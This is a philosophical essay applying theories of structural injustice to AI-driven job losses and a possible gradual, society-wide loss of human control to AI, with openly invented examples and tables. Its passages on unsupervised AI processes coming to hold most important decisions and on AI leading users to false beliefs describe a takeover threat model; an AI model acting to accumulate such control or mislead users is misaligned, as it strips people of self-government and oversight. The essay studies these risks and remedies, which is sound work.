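In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown (2024) argues that Young paid too little attention to power, and returns to the example of Sandy's landlord. The landlord has power over Sandy before either of them acts, because the law lets him sell the building. As an owner, he also has an interest in keeping the housing market as it is. He could campaign for tenants' rights instead, but that would probably cost him money. Powerful people and organisations have more "elbow room", a phrase McKeown borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They can more easily resist such pressures and change the rules for everyone.

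Her three types of structural injustice follow from this. Bulgan and Gentile (2024), in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, summarise the definitions from her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). An injustice is pure if no powerful person, company or state could remedy it. It is avoidable if one of them could remedy it but fails to act, and deliberate if one that could remedy it instead keeps the unjust structure in place on purpose, for its own benefit.

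McKeown considers homelessness avoidable because rich states could end it but do not. Her example of a deliberate injustice is sweatshop labor, in which multinational companies lobby governments to keep garment workers' wages low and threaten to take their business elsewhere.

The test does not always give an obvious answer. Branford and Kraft classify the race for benchmark scores as avoidable, although it looks pure because no single company started it and most researchers mean well. Their reasons are that the harms are now well known and that the big technology companies could change how the field tests its models. They may overestimate how freely a single company can act. One that stopped publishing its scores might lose customers to a rival that continued. Several leading companies acting together, or a regulator, could do more.

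### One translator and three injustices

Imagine Ana, who has just qualified as a translator. The agency where she hopes to work charges €100 for a document that costs it €90 to translate. Then its rivals adopt AI, which lowers their cost to €50, and the market price falls to €60. The agency would lose €30 on every document if it kept using human translators, so it switches to AI and stops hiring.

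The agency could not have saved Ana's career, because its customers would have gone to its rivals. But her loss meets the test for a pure structural injustice only if no other powerful agent, such as a government, a major customer or a group of companies, could remedy it either. It would also fail the test if the agency had no serious competitors, because the agency could then use AI, still charge €100, and spend part of its €50 profit on training beginners.

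Now suppose that Ana's government collects a lot of extra tax from companies that profit from AI. It could pay for her retraining and support her in the meantime, but it cuts other taxes instead. Even a generous government might be unable to restore the old demand for human translators, but this one could easily keep Ana out of poverty. The loss of her profession may therefore be a pure structural injustice, while the poverty that follows is an avoidable one.

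How much a government can do about the losses depends on where the profits from AI go. Poverty that would be an avoidable injustice in the United States might be closer to a pure structural injustice in a small country that imports all its AI and so collects little tax on the profits.

Wong doubts that governments and employers usually deserve blame for failing to help, because money for retraining could instead have supported promising new companies or important industries. This is a reasonable defence when money is short, but it weakens as AI makes an economy richer. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, output doubles about every four years after wages collapse. A government that could tax that output could soon support everyone in Ana's position without cutting anything else.

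Calling the unemployment natural doesn't excuse a government either. Economists use "natural" for the level of unemployment that a government cannot reduce by stimulating demand without causing ever-higher inflation. But Wong points out that decisions about schools, tariffs and industrial policy can change that level.

Finally, suppose the government does propose a levy on AI companies to pay for retraining. The largest company threatens to build its next data centre abroad, and the government gives in. If the company knew that people like Ana would be harmed and made the threat to protect its profits, the injustice is deliberate, like that of the sweatshops.

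Lobbying alone does not prove this. The company might sincerely believe that the levy would do more harm than good, or it might object only to a badly written clause. Offering it a better levy that cost it the same could test this. If it still threatened to leave, it probably objected to paying. Some AI companies have also lobbied for stricter rules, as Anthropic did when Amodei asked for legal penalties.

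Ana could suffer all three types of injustice in the same year, and one type can turn into another over time. At first, perhaps nobody realises that AI is closing off a whole profession. Once a government knows this and has the money to help, its failure to help is avoidable. When the winners start using their gains to block reform, part of the injustice becomes deliberate.

McKeown's test could be more precise about such changes. In Bulgan and Gentile's summary, the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi objects that she does not analyse whether the harm was foreseeable. A government that had the money but no warning seems less at fault than one that ignored years of warnings, yet both failed to remedy a harm when they could have.

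### Losing to a better method

The agency's owner might reply that Ana is in the same position as the baker. The political theorist Tom Parr argues that what he calls competition harms are permissible if there is good reason to preserve the competition that causes them. Societies let firms win customers with better methods because this makes goods cheaper and better over time. On this view, a firm that automates is only taking part in a fair system.

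Wong agrees that such a firm has done nothing wrong, but replies that individually acceptable rules can still produce an injustice together, especially when the people who gain are not the people who lose.

Parr seems right about the job itself, because nobody can demand that customers keep paying for human translation. His defence of what happens after Ana loses it is less convincing. The baker can try a new speciality or work for her rival, and competition is easier to accept when the losers get another chance. If AI learned new tasks faster than people could, Ana might retrain twice and find both new occupations closed to her. She would then have much less reason to accept the rules under which she lost.

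The philosopher David Estlund compares structural harms to natural disasters and asks whether people can reasonably resent a harm that no one caused by doing wrong. Such a harm might be bad without being a wrong. Bulgan and Gentile adapt Sandy's story with this comparison in mind. Their character, Jane, loses her job, can no longer afford her apartment, and moves into public housing, which an earthquake then makes uninhabitable.

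Bulgan and Gentile still think Jane suffers an injustice, although nobody caused the earthquake. She has no reason to resent the earthquake, but she can object to a housing system that gave her nowhere else to go, because people made that system and can change it. People can object to the rules under which AI spreads for the same reason. Estlund's doubt is stronger in pure cases, where nobody powerful could have done better. Ana may grieve for her profession and have nobody to resent for its disappearance, but she can resent a government that could have kept her out of poverty.

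### When the wrongdoers have names

The company that defeated the levy raises the opposite problem, because it seems to have simply wronged Ana. Bulgan and Gentile report two objections. Rossella De Bernardi asks whether we should call an injustice structural when particular agents intentionally cause it or could change it, and Mara Marin worries that McKeown's types confuse structural injustice with the misconduct of particular agents. Young's definition supports both objections, since it separates structural injustice from the wrongful acts of individuals and the repressive policies of states.

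One way to tell whether a harm is structural is to imagine replacing the wrongdoer. If a company's managers forge its safety tests, replacing them with honest managers would end the harm, so we can call it fraud without a theory of structural injustice. Honest managers at Ana's AI company would withdraw the threat to leave, but the government would still depend on companies that can build elsewhere, and another company could make the same threat the following year. The first company acted wrongly, but its threat worked because states compete for data centres.

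Branford and Kraft make a similar point about AI testing. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but it and the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, kept this quiet until OpenAI announced a model and advertised its results on the test. Earlier disclosure would have made that score easier to judge, but it would not have ended the competition for high scores.

### When services become cheaper

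A more optimistic objection is that Ana may end up better off than she would have been without AI. Wong reports a calculation by the economists Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager that cheaper Chinese imports gave consumers about $411,000 in purchasing power for every American job lost. The lost jobs paid about $40,000 a year, so consumers could have given each displaced worker ten years' wages and still come out ahead. If AI made legal advice, medicine and teaching much cheaper, the gains could be far larger.

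But consumers did not give up ten years' wages, and Wong points out that the people who lost their jobs were unlikely to be the ones who gained most. Cheaper goods alone rarely make up for a lost income. If Ana lives on €12,000 a year in benefits instead of a €40,000 salary, prices would have to fall by 70% for her to buy as much as the salary would have bought. Some services might become that cheap, but her rent probably would not.

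If prices did fall that far, or if the government made up the difference, Ana would no longer be poor. She might still have a complaint, as an example from Himmelreich and Lim shows. An employer secretly uses AI to track what its staff eat and how they exercise, and then serves them lunches that improve their health. The staff are better off, but the employer has still wronged them by spying on them, which we would miss if we counted only harms and benefits.

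Ana could likewise live comfortably on an income that a minister can cut at will. That threat of domination is enough to meet Young's definition, even if she never goes hungry. A generous income would do more to reduce the threat if the law protected it and she could help change that law.

Wong adds that unemployed people lose respect and a recognised way of contributing to society. These losses may not last. Many pensioners are respected even though they do no paid work, and if most people stopped working, unemployment might carry no stigma.

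Many early losses are not unjust. An early adopter has no claim to keep its advantage when rivals catch up, and an experienced translator has no claim to keep very high fees if the lower ones still provide a comfortable living. Beginners who cannot get a start in any skilled occupation have a strong claim of injustice if others are growing rich from the same change and could afford to help them. So do people whose employers or governments no longer have to bargain with them, even if their incomes are rising.

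## Can one theory cover both the early and the universal losses?

Beginners shut out of skilled work can point to people who gain from the same change and could afford to help them. If owners and officials later lost control to AI as well, there would be no such people left to point to, although the loss would be much larger. It would be odd if a theory condemned the smaller loss but not the larger one. That thought suggests a continuity argument:

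1. The same processes cause the early losses and the universal loss.
2. Whether a process is unjust does not depend on whether anyone still benefits from it.
3. So if the process is a structural injustice at first, it remains one after everybody has lost, and one theory fits both stages.

The argument is a reconstruction, because work on gradual disempowerment rarely mentions Young, and her followers mostly study harms that affect only some groups. The numerical example below and the application of these philosophers' ideas to a universal loss are also new.

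### Do the same processes cause both losses?

Overfishing shows how one process can produce winners and losers first and a general loss later. In the 1980s, small boats off Newfoundland caught fewer cod near the shore, while large trawlers still made good catches further out. By 1992 so few cod remained that the Canadian government closed the fishery to small boats and trawlers alike.

Delegation to AI might work in the same way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), the conference version of their paper, that humans would lose influence because AI replaces their work and thought. A clerk loses her job for the same reason. Davidson doubts that everyone will lose power, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he praises the paper for showing how competition and social structure contribute to both misalignment and power concentration.

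*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, suggests a step between the two stages. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose a consultant wins contracts because her AI makes her faster, but relying on it has given her false beliefs or led her to recommend things she doesn't really value. She has beaten her rivals but has already suffered what the paper calls situational disempowerment. If enough such teams win, a growing amount of important work will conflict with human values even though people still take part in it. The paper presents this as a possibility rather than a finding.

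The early losses require much less than the universal loss does. A clerk can lose her job only because a machine is cheaper. For her employer to lose power too, owners must fail to prevent one of two developments: either those who stay in control keep losing out to competitors, or ownership stops giving real power. Similarly, overfishing doesn't have to end in the collapse of fish stocks if a government limits the catch in time.

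The reasons the process continues may also change. Himmelreich and Lim distinguish the causes that trigger an injustice from those that maintain it. Railway tracks illustrate the difference. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible track widths, and Jedlička says the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. That standard now remains because it would be so expensive to replace.

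In his chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, Wolff suggests how structural injustices maintain themselves. Ordinary practices have unintended side effects. Powerful people change a practice when its side effects hurt them, but may not even notice when they hurt only others. Over time, the practices that survive tend to favour the powerful, although nobody planned this.

That explains the early losses from AI well, since owners who save on wages have little reason to stop. But it predicts that the losses won't become universal, because owners should change course once the process begins to hurt them. Competition might keep the process going even then. Wolff discusses Karl Marx's view that competition trapped factory owners as well as workers. Even an owner who wanted to pay more than the market wage would probably go out of business if she did. Owners might similarly delegate to AI at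 first because they gain from it, and later because stopping would put them out of business.

The first premise is therefore only partly true. Delegation contributes to both losses, but it is not enough to cause the universal loss by itself, and different people or pressures may sustain the process at different times.

### When a gradual change crosses a threshold

Even if the causes were identical, the two losses might deserve different moral judgements. Imagine a supermarket chain that buys up a town's shops one by one. The purchases are much alike, but the first hardly matters, while by the last the chain has a monopoly and customers have nowhere else to go. Sankaran (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, argues that judging only people and their actions overlooks morally important features of society that arise at large scale.

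A hypothetical country with invented numbers can show how this could happen with AI. In this example, a group's share of control is the share of important decisions it can make or reverse. Unsupervised AI processes hold the share that no person can effectively check or undo. The example also assumes that changing the country's basic rules takes more than half of all control.

| Stage | Owners | Workers | Unsupervised AI processes | Which people can change the rules? |
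|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | 0% | Workers, if they act together |
| Midway | 65% | 15% | 20% | Owners, even without the workers |
| End | 4% | 1% | 95% | Nobody |

Suppose the shares change at a steady rate between the midway stage and the end. About a quarter of the way through, the owners' share of control falls below half, so they need the workers' help to change the rules. Two-fifths of the way through, the combined share of all people has fallen to half, and after that they can no longer change the rules.

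Nothing unusual has to happen on the day they cross that line, and firms may delegate no faster than they did the day before. But people who could have changed the rules by agreeing with one another no longer can. In McKeown's terms, an injustice that was avoidable could after that be at most a pure one.

Real societies have no exact threshold of this kind. A general with a few thousand soldiers can sometimes change the rules, and a large majority of voters sometimes cannot. But a vague threshold can still matter. We can tell a bald man from one with a full head of hair, even though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald.

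A single theory can cover losses on both sides of a threshold, just as one theory of property can explain why stealing a loaf and stealing a farm are both wrong. The continuity argument fails only if the reasons for calling the midway stage unjust no longer apply at the end.

### Young's definition at each stage

At the start, we cannot tell from the shares alone whether there is a structural injustice. The workers as a group hold most of the control, but if ten in every hundred people are owners, each owner has six times as much control as each worker. Young's definition also covers threats, so the workers could already be suffering an injustice if the owners were about to replace them and leave them without a livelihood.

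The midway stage fits the definition much better. The workers have lost three-quarters of their control and are more exposed to domination or deprivation, while the same process has given the owners more power over the workers. The owners are in danger too, because AI processes already hold a fifth of all control. The owners still count as beneficiaries, because the definition does not require them to be safe.

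At the end, almost everyone faces the threat that Young describes, but it is unclear who could benefit. The beneficiaries might be AI systems, or people in other countries, since Jedlička expects countries to take different courses. People in a country that kept control of its AI could benefit if it grew rich by trading with a country that had lost control, but then the loss would not be universal.

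The remaining candidates are the country's own owners, who still have four times the workers' share. Their four per cent might be enough to dominate people who have even less, though it is too little to govern a country. A gang leader in a prison can terrorise the other inmates even though the guards can lock him in his cell. In the same way, an owner might decide who gets the few goods that people still control. Young's definition would then apply to the owner's power over the workers, but it would not explain what was wrong with the loss that owners and workers had both suffered, just as the gang leader's conduct does not explain what is wrong with locking up innocent people.

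### Can there be injustice without a beneficiary?

The second premise looks plausible because many injustices remain injustices even after the wrongdoer loses what he gained. A thief who drops the stolen money in a river has still wronged his victim, and a dictator who ruins his country and himself in a reckless war has still wronged his subjects.

Both examples have a culprit, however, whose conduct is wrong whether or not they gain from it. Structural injustice can arise without a culprit. In Young's account, it differs from bad luck partly because some people gain from it. If there is no culprit and nobody gains, we need some other reason to call the harm unjust.

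The premise can also be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that if a process was unjust while it had winners, their later losses don't change that. This is true, as the thief example shows, but it concerns only the past. The stronger reading is that a process can be unjust while it harms everyone and benefits nobody. The continuity argument needs the stronger reading, but the premise seems plausible because of the weaker one.

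If Young's definition is strict, it contradicts the stronger claim. Wolff prefers to read it as giving only a sufficient condition, in which case it neither contradicts nor supports the claim, because something can fail to meet a sufficient condition and still qualify.

There is no agreed account of structural injustice to settle the matter. A review of Browne and McKeown's collection lists which features make structural injustice unjust among the questions at the forefront of the debate. A defender of the continuity argument could count the past winners as beneficiaries, count the inequality that remains at the end, or drop the beneficiary condition. Someone who finds none of these convincing could keep separate theories of injustice and catastrophe.

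### Counting the past winners

A court can treat ten years of fraud as one crime without finding a separate gain on each day. We might likewise judge the whole course of disempowerment together, so that the owners' gains midway count. One advantage is that the winners aren't excused merely because they later lose their gains. The leader in Krueger's example, who enjoys a century of power and then lets an AI take over, has benefited at other people's expense even if he is powerless afterwards.

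But the fact that some people won earlier does not explain why a later situation is unjust. Himmelreich and Lim describe the theory of structural injustice as forward-looking, because its purpose is to identify and reform the causes that operate now. Slavery and legal segregation created racial disadvantage in the United States, but poverty and other mechanisms help maintain it today. If the owners' gains had disappeared by the end, those gains could not be keeping everyone powerless, although a structure the owners had built might be.

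A second country might also start with owners holding 40% of control and workers 60%, but there both groups lose control at the same proportional rate until owners have 2%, workers have 3%, and AI processes have 95%. Neither group ever gains control at the other's expense. If a universal loss is unjust because some people gained along the way, the first country has suffered an injustice and the second has not, even though AI processes end up with the same share of control in both.

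That may be the right judgement of their histories, since the owners profited from the workers' loss only in the first country. But it still leaves us without a judgement on the fact that people in both countries control only a twentieth of what they once did.

Another version of this answer treats an earlier generation as the winner. If people at the midway stage enjoy cheap goods but leave their grandchildren a society that nobody can steer, the grandchildren have a serious complaint. The complaint does not fit Young's definition, because the benefit and the harm come at different times. But anyone who thinks it unjust to use up what later generations will need can condemn the earlier generation's conduct without that definition. If AI spread quickly, though, there might be no earlier generation to accuse, because the losers could be the winners themselves twenty years later.

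### Counting the inequality that remains

The owners still have more control than the workers at the end, so we could call that inequality the injustice. Whether it is large depends on how we measure it.

| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' share minus workers' share | 50 points | 3 points |
| Owners' share divided by workers' share | 4.3 | 4 |
| One owner's control divided by one worker's | 39 | 36 |

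The last row again assumes that one in ten people is an owner. The gap in percentage points has almost vanished, but both ratios have hardly changed. We could therefore call the end nearly equal, judging by the gap, or about as unequal as before, judging by the ratios.

Neither description covers the main loss. Suppose the owners redistributed their control so that everyone in the country had the same amount. The inequality between people would be gone, but AI processes would still hold 95% of the control. If we objected only to the inequality, we would have to say the problem was solved.

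How much the remaining inequality matters depends on how well people live. A fourfold advantage could decide who eats under absolute disempowerment, but it might be trivial under relative disempowerment, when everyone is comfortable and the advantage applies only to minor choices because no one controls where society is heading.

The workers may still have a claim against the owners, especially in a famine. Wolff thinks injustice is most obvious when a social structure harms people who were already badly off. But this claim is about how people share the little they have left, and they could settle it fairly without recovering anything they have lost.

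### Dropping the beneficiary condition

Some definitions of structural injustice do not mention beneficiaries. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Collins quotes the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who says structural injustice occurs when the practices that make up a social structure distort our understanding of what is valuable, or organise us in ways that are unjust, harmful or wrong. A culture in which AI systems taught people to want the wrong things could meet the first part of this definition, and a loss of control that left people hungry could meet the second.

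The word "harmful" may be too broad. If every harmful way of organising people were unjust, badly timed traffic lights would be a structural injustice. In a traffic jam, each driver sets out to save time, but all of them lose time. Young herself used this example in 1994 to illustrate what the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre called counter-finality, in which people's combined actions bring about the opposite of what they intended. Wolff regards traffic jams as a structural harm but not an injustice.

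Haslanger also gives more specific examples, such as an unjust distribution of resources or a violation of democratic equality. These exclude most traffic jams, but they make the universal loss harder to classify. If everybody were equally powerless, people would still be equal even though there would be no democracy. We would have to explain why people are entitled to govern themselves, not only why they are entitled to as much power as their neighbours.

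According to Wolff, a structural injustice has four elements: a social structure, a process that keeps it in place, significant harm or a risk of it, and a reason to regard that harm as an injustice. If the forecast of universal loss came true, the first three would be present, and an explanation would still have to supply the fourth. Wolff suggests several possible reasons that do not require anyone to benefit.

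One explanation is that the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged. This would apply to the workers but not to the owners. Another is that the harm is grossly disproportionate, as when a small change in the tax code happens to ruin small companies. In the invented country, the workers lose 98% of their original control and the owners lose 90%. Measured from the midway stage, the workers lose 93% and the owners 94%. The workers do worse over the whole period, but the losses are too even for disproportion to explain what is wrong with the universal loss.

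The most promising reason is that the change upsets legitimate expectations, an idea Wolff takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Families might move to an area for its good bus service, only for the company to cancel it at short notice. They could feel unjustly treated even if they were not otherwise disadvantaged. Similarly, people choose careers, save money and have children on the assumption that humans will continue to run their societies. Owners and workers share this assumption, so both could complain if it proved false.

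But expectations are a weak basis for the complaint. Human control may end without anyone having decided to end it, unlike the bus service, which someone decided to cancel. Shopkeepers also expect their customers to keep coming, and Wolff notes that people would dispute whether they suffer an injustice when shoppers move online. The most important problem is that expectations adapt. A person born at the end would never have expected humans to make the important decisions, because she would have grown up knowing that AI systems made them, yet her loss would be at least as great as her grandmother's.

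The peace researcher Johan Galtung avoided this problem in 1969 with a broader idea, structural violence. In his definition, which Wolff quotes, violence is present when influences on people keep their actual physical and mental condition below what it could have been. The definition does not depend on what anyone expects or who profits, so it would cover a universal loss of power that left people worse off than they could have been. It might not cover people who lived well under AI. Galtung too had unequal societies in mind, since he thought that violence built into a structure appears as unequal power and unequal chances in life.

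We can therefore drop the beneficiary condition without absurdity, but a defender of a single theory must still explain why the universal loss is an injustice and not only a terrible harm. The best answer is probably that people have a right to share in governing themselves regardless of what they expect, but Young's definition does not include that right.

### Keeping two theories

Another possibility is to use separate theories for injustice and catastrophe. The theory of injustice would cover what people owe one another and how they divide gains and losses, and the theory of catastrophe would cover how much people lose and whether they can recover it.

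Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, uses a comparison with natural disasters to give a reason for separating the early losses from the universal ones. A hurricane could in principle produce the same social conditions as human conduct, so the conditions alone do not seem to warrant resentment.

We can apply his test to the end stage by imagining that a natural disease permanently damaged everyone's memory and concentration, so AI systems had to take over 95% of important decisions. This would be a catastrophe, but people would have nobody to resent for it. If the same distribution of control is an injustice when it results from competition between companies, the injustice must lie in how it came about.

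Estlund does not claim to have shown that a structure can never be wrong in itself. He declined to conclude either way in the 2020 draft, and he still framed the issue as a question in the title of a 2025 talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*

Collins replies that he misunderstands what a social structure is. She thinks of it as a network of roles that persists while different people fill them, much as a machine can survive the replacement of its parts. A hurricane could cause the same poverty as a structure does, but it could not create the structure. She argues that people can be angry at a structure while expressing that anger to other people. A woman who rages against patriarchy can improve her listeners' moral understanding even if none of them is to blame.

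Collins discusses an example from Estlund in which a patient will die unless Dr Slice cuts him open and Dr Patch sews him up. Neither is willing to help, so each can say that the operation would have been impossible anyway. The heads of two AI companies are in a similar position if neither is willing to slow down and neither can stop the race alone. For Collins, the doctors' refusal is a structural injustice only if their social roles steer them towards it. The company heads' roles may steer them towards racing, because anyone who replaced them would face the same investors and rivals. People could then be right to resent the structure of the race.

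It is less clear that they could still resent it at the end. Collins describes social structures as made up of human beings in relation to one another, but by then AI processes would fill most of the important roles. Anger would mainly reach people who could no longer change anything, or AI systems that might not care. A protest could still show that the protesters believed in human self-government, but it could achieve much more at the midway stage, when some of its audience would still have power.

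An older idea of injustice doesn't depend on winners or resentment. Estlund mentions that for Plato, a society might be unjust because it is badly formed, even if it wrongs no particular person. In Plato's *Republic*, a city is just when each part does its proper work, so a city whose rulers had stopped ruling would be unjust, whoever profited. With Plato's meaning, we could call both stages unjust, but our complaint would be different from Sandy's.

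The main danger in keeping two theories is that people may treat the universal loss as nobody's concern. Wolff warns that when no individual is to blame, people can stop holding anyone responsible and mistake an injustice for a misfortune. But we can work to prevent a serious harm without calling it an injustice, just as engineers build flood defences without first finding someone who wronged the people at risk.

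A theory of catastrophe would have its own difficulties. Himmelreich and Lim discuss the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is in agony after an accident at a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are enjoying. If we only add up pleasure and pain, enough viewers might justify leaving him there. The same reasoning might justify giving up human control if AI made billions of people slightly more comfortable. Anyone who calls relative disempowerment a catastrophe therefore has to explain why control matters apart from comfort.

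Both theories can apply at the same time. At the midway stage, the workers already suffer an injustice while everyone faces a possible catastrophe. At the end, a harm that reaches everybody could still fall unjustly on the poor, as with climate change.

### One explanation and two verdicts

Two moral theories can share one account of what is happening. Himmelreich and Lim divide the theory of structural injustice into an analytical part, which explains outcomes in terms of social structures, and an evaluative part, which is a theory of justice. In their hospital example, the first part explains why the algorithm gave Black patients fewer places in a care programme, and the second has to explain why that difference is unjust.

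The continuity argument is more convincing if we apply it only to the causes of the losses. The numbers of cod caught and spawned can explain both why the small boats suffered first and why the trawlers suffered later, but the small-boat crews' complaint against the trawlers is still different from everyone's reason to regret the loss of the cod. Similarly, a single account of delegation could explain why workers lose bargaining power and how owners might later lose control, if it included the additional causes of the later loss.

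A shared explanation would also help people notice small losses that add up. Himmelreich and Lim point out that the hospital algorithm may do little harm alone but adds to other disadvantages Black patients face. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers, then its staff, then its strategy may likewise give up little at each step. Someone who judged each decision separately could approve them all without noticing that nobody in the company could reverse them anymore.

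The choice of measure would still influence which losses researchers noticed. In the invented country, people's total share of control falls from 100% to 80% by the midway stage, which looks modest even though the workers have lost three-quarters of what they had. A researcher who compared only owners with workers would miss the later loss, because the ratio between the two groups barely changes from the midway stage to the end, while both lose more than nine-tenths of their remaining control.

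## Who is responsible, and which remedies help at both stages

People can decide who should act against a universal loss of power before agreeing whether it would be an injustice or a catastrophe. Young's account of responsibility helps here because it concerns what people should change from now on rather than whom to punish for the past.

### Young's four grounds

A court usually looks for someone whose voluntary act caused a harm, such as a company whose tanker spilled oil on a beach, and makes that party pay. Young calls this the liability model. She wants to keep it for cases like a factory manager who has union organisers beaten, but it has limited use in the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer, an exporter and a contractor, who split the work among many small factories and people sewing at home. If blamed, a factory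 owner could often reply truthfully that he was close to bankruptcy, and everyone further up the chain could reply that they employed none of the workers.

Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain the process, including shoppers and the workers themselves, shares responsibility for changing it. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott changes nothing. The agency that stopped hiring translators like Ana is part of a similar chain, along with its customers, the company that built the AI and the pension funds that own shares in that company.

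These people do not all have to do the same amount. The Carnegie Council's summary of a talk Young gave on sweatshops explains her four grounds for deciding how much effort a person owes to a cause. The first is power, the capacity to change the process. The second is privilege, an advantaged position within the process, which often gives people the means to help even if they are not powerful. The third is interest, which people have if they would gain from change, as the victims would. The fourth is collective ability, which people have if they belong to unions, universities or other groups that can mobilise others.

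Young assigns responsibility only to people who take part in the process. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. For example, the American and Chinese governments might both trust a diplomat from a country that neither builds nor uses much AI. If she could help them agree on a slowdown, it would be strange to excuse her from trying because her country was not competing to build AI.

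### When a winner should act

How the four grounds apply to a transitional winner changes over time. The owner of the shipping company who replaces her staff with AI has the most power and privilege in the early years. She probably also has collective ability, through a trade association that ministers listen to. If the pessimists are right, she has an interest in changing course from the start, because she will eventually lose control of her company. But she cannot know that in the early years, and by the time the danger is obvious, she may be unable to do much about it.

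To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that keeping control is worth 100 to her and that acting to protect it, for instance by campaigning for strict rules on her own industry, leaves her worse off by 10.

| Stage | Chance, as she sees it, that she will otherwise lose control | Chance that acting would prevent the loss | Expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4 |
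| Middle | 30% | 50% | 15 |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9 |

If she considers only herself, she acts in the middle period or not at all. But if a convincing early warning raised her first estimate from 5% to 30%, acting early would be worth 24 to her, more than acting at any later time.

On Young's account, the owner should not wait for such a warning, because her power and privilege already make her responsible for what happens to her former staff. But she may later lose that responsibility. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown cites Onora O'Neill's principle that we cannot coherently give obligations to agents who cannot carry them out. By this principle, owners who hold 4% of control in a country where AI processes hold 95% cannot be responsible for changing its rules. We could still blame them for having waited, but that would return us to the liability model.

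Workers also have limited time to press for change. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) applies Young's model to the people who prepare data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. Drawing on a field study by Muldoon, Graham and Cant, she describes very short contracts, extremely long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. These workers have the strongest motive to change the industry, and she expects companies to need people to test and repair their data for the foreseeable future. But companies can easily move the work to another country, and technology companies control much of the social media that a public campaign would use. If AI learned to prepare the data without help, these workers would still have the same interest in change, but companies would no longer be harmed by their strikes.

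Buddeberg admits that the present political climate gives little hope of success against such powerful companies, but argues that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the odds. This is compatible with O'Neill's principle, because people can join a campaign even if it will probably fail.

### Blame and capacity

Young avoided blame partly because people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. The head of an AI company who hears that she is endangering humanity will point to her rivals, and she may be right that they would continue without her.

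McKeown (2024), in *With Power Comes Responsibility*, is more willing to assign blame, arguing that the most powerful agents are the most culpable. She also argues that power plays a different role in pure, avoidable and deliberate injustices, so responsibility is divided differently in each. Ordinary people are still responsible, but mainly for putting pressure on agents who can do what they cannot. For example, citizens cannot tax a data centre themselves, but they can campaign against a government that refuses to.

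This fits the early losses well. The company that defeated the levy for Ana's retraining knew what it was doing and gained from it. A universal loss would be harder to call deliberate, because hardly anyone wants to lose power along with everyone else. Bufacchi objects that McKeown does not analyse intention enough, and that gap matters here. A company head might lobby against human oversight to raise profits, knowing that this would also weaken people's control over AI. She would intend the profit but only foresee the loss of control. We could still call her conduct reckless, and the loss avoidable if she could have prevented it.

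Jude Browne emphasises how hard it is to find a culprit. Her chapter in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, which she edited with McKeown, concerns the "untraceability" of structural injustice. In her work on technology, she asks who is politically responsible for social changes that nobody can trace to a particular developer or user. She favours giving panels of randomly chosen citizens a role in the public bodies that oversee AI.

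McKeown and Browne disagree less than they might seem to, because a harm can sometimes be stopped even when its causes can't be traced. If one government or company could halt a loss of human control by itself, blame in McKeown's sense is appropriate even if the causes are untraceable. If several would have to act together to halt it, Young's shared responsibility is more useful, at least until one of them refuses a fair agreement that the others have accepted. Threatening the winners with punishment could also give them another reason to hold on to power.

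### Plans for sharing income and capital

A remedy can change how people divide the control they have, or how much control people have in total. In the invented country from the previous section, owners hold 65% of control midway, workers 15% and unsupervised AI processes 20%. If the owners gave half of their control to the workers, owners would have 32.5% and workers 47.5%. The early inequality would be gone, but people together would still have 80%, and they would still go on to lose that 80% unless the workers used their new power to prevent it.

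The plans that Trammell and Ho compare could all distribute the same fraction of national income, but they give people different amounts of control over the capital that produces it.

| Plan | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever rich owners give | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | The owners, within laws that citizens can vote to change |
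| Universal basic services | Free necessities, such as food and housing | The owners, within the same laws |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from companies the state partly owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | Citizens, if the shares carry votes |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Their own equipment, with a device that can stop it | Citizens, legally and physically |

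Philanthropy could relieve early poverty, but it does nothing to prevent a loss that affects everyone. Owners might keep giving because each values the others' cooperation and expects the others to give. A quarrel among them could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

A *basic income* would reduce early inequality much more reliably. By itself it would not slow the transfer of decisions to AI, although people could use some of the money to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why they might not buy enough. People used to living on wages may save too little or trust the state too much, and small investors may be unable to buy into private companies. Some of the benefit of widespread ownership also goes to other people, so individuals have too little reason to buy shares. For example, if a few people owned fleets of drones that could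 build more drones, everyone else would be in danger, including those who had saved carefully.

*Basic services* would protect people who might spend a cash income badly, and could meet their needs as well as cash. But people can't save a free apartment or exchange it for voting shares, so this plan would reduce early inequality but leave them with fewer ways to gain control later.

A *sovereign wealth fund* could help at both stages. Alaska's pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to pay for public services. As a large shareholder, a fund could also vote to keep people in charge of companies' AI, and it would keep its votes and dividends if a company moved abroad. But the officials who ran the fund would have great influence over the economy, and citizens would lose control of it if they lost control of the government.

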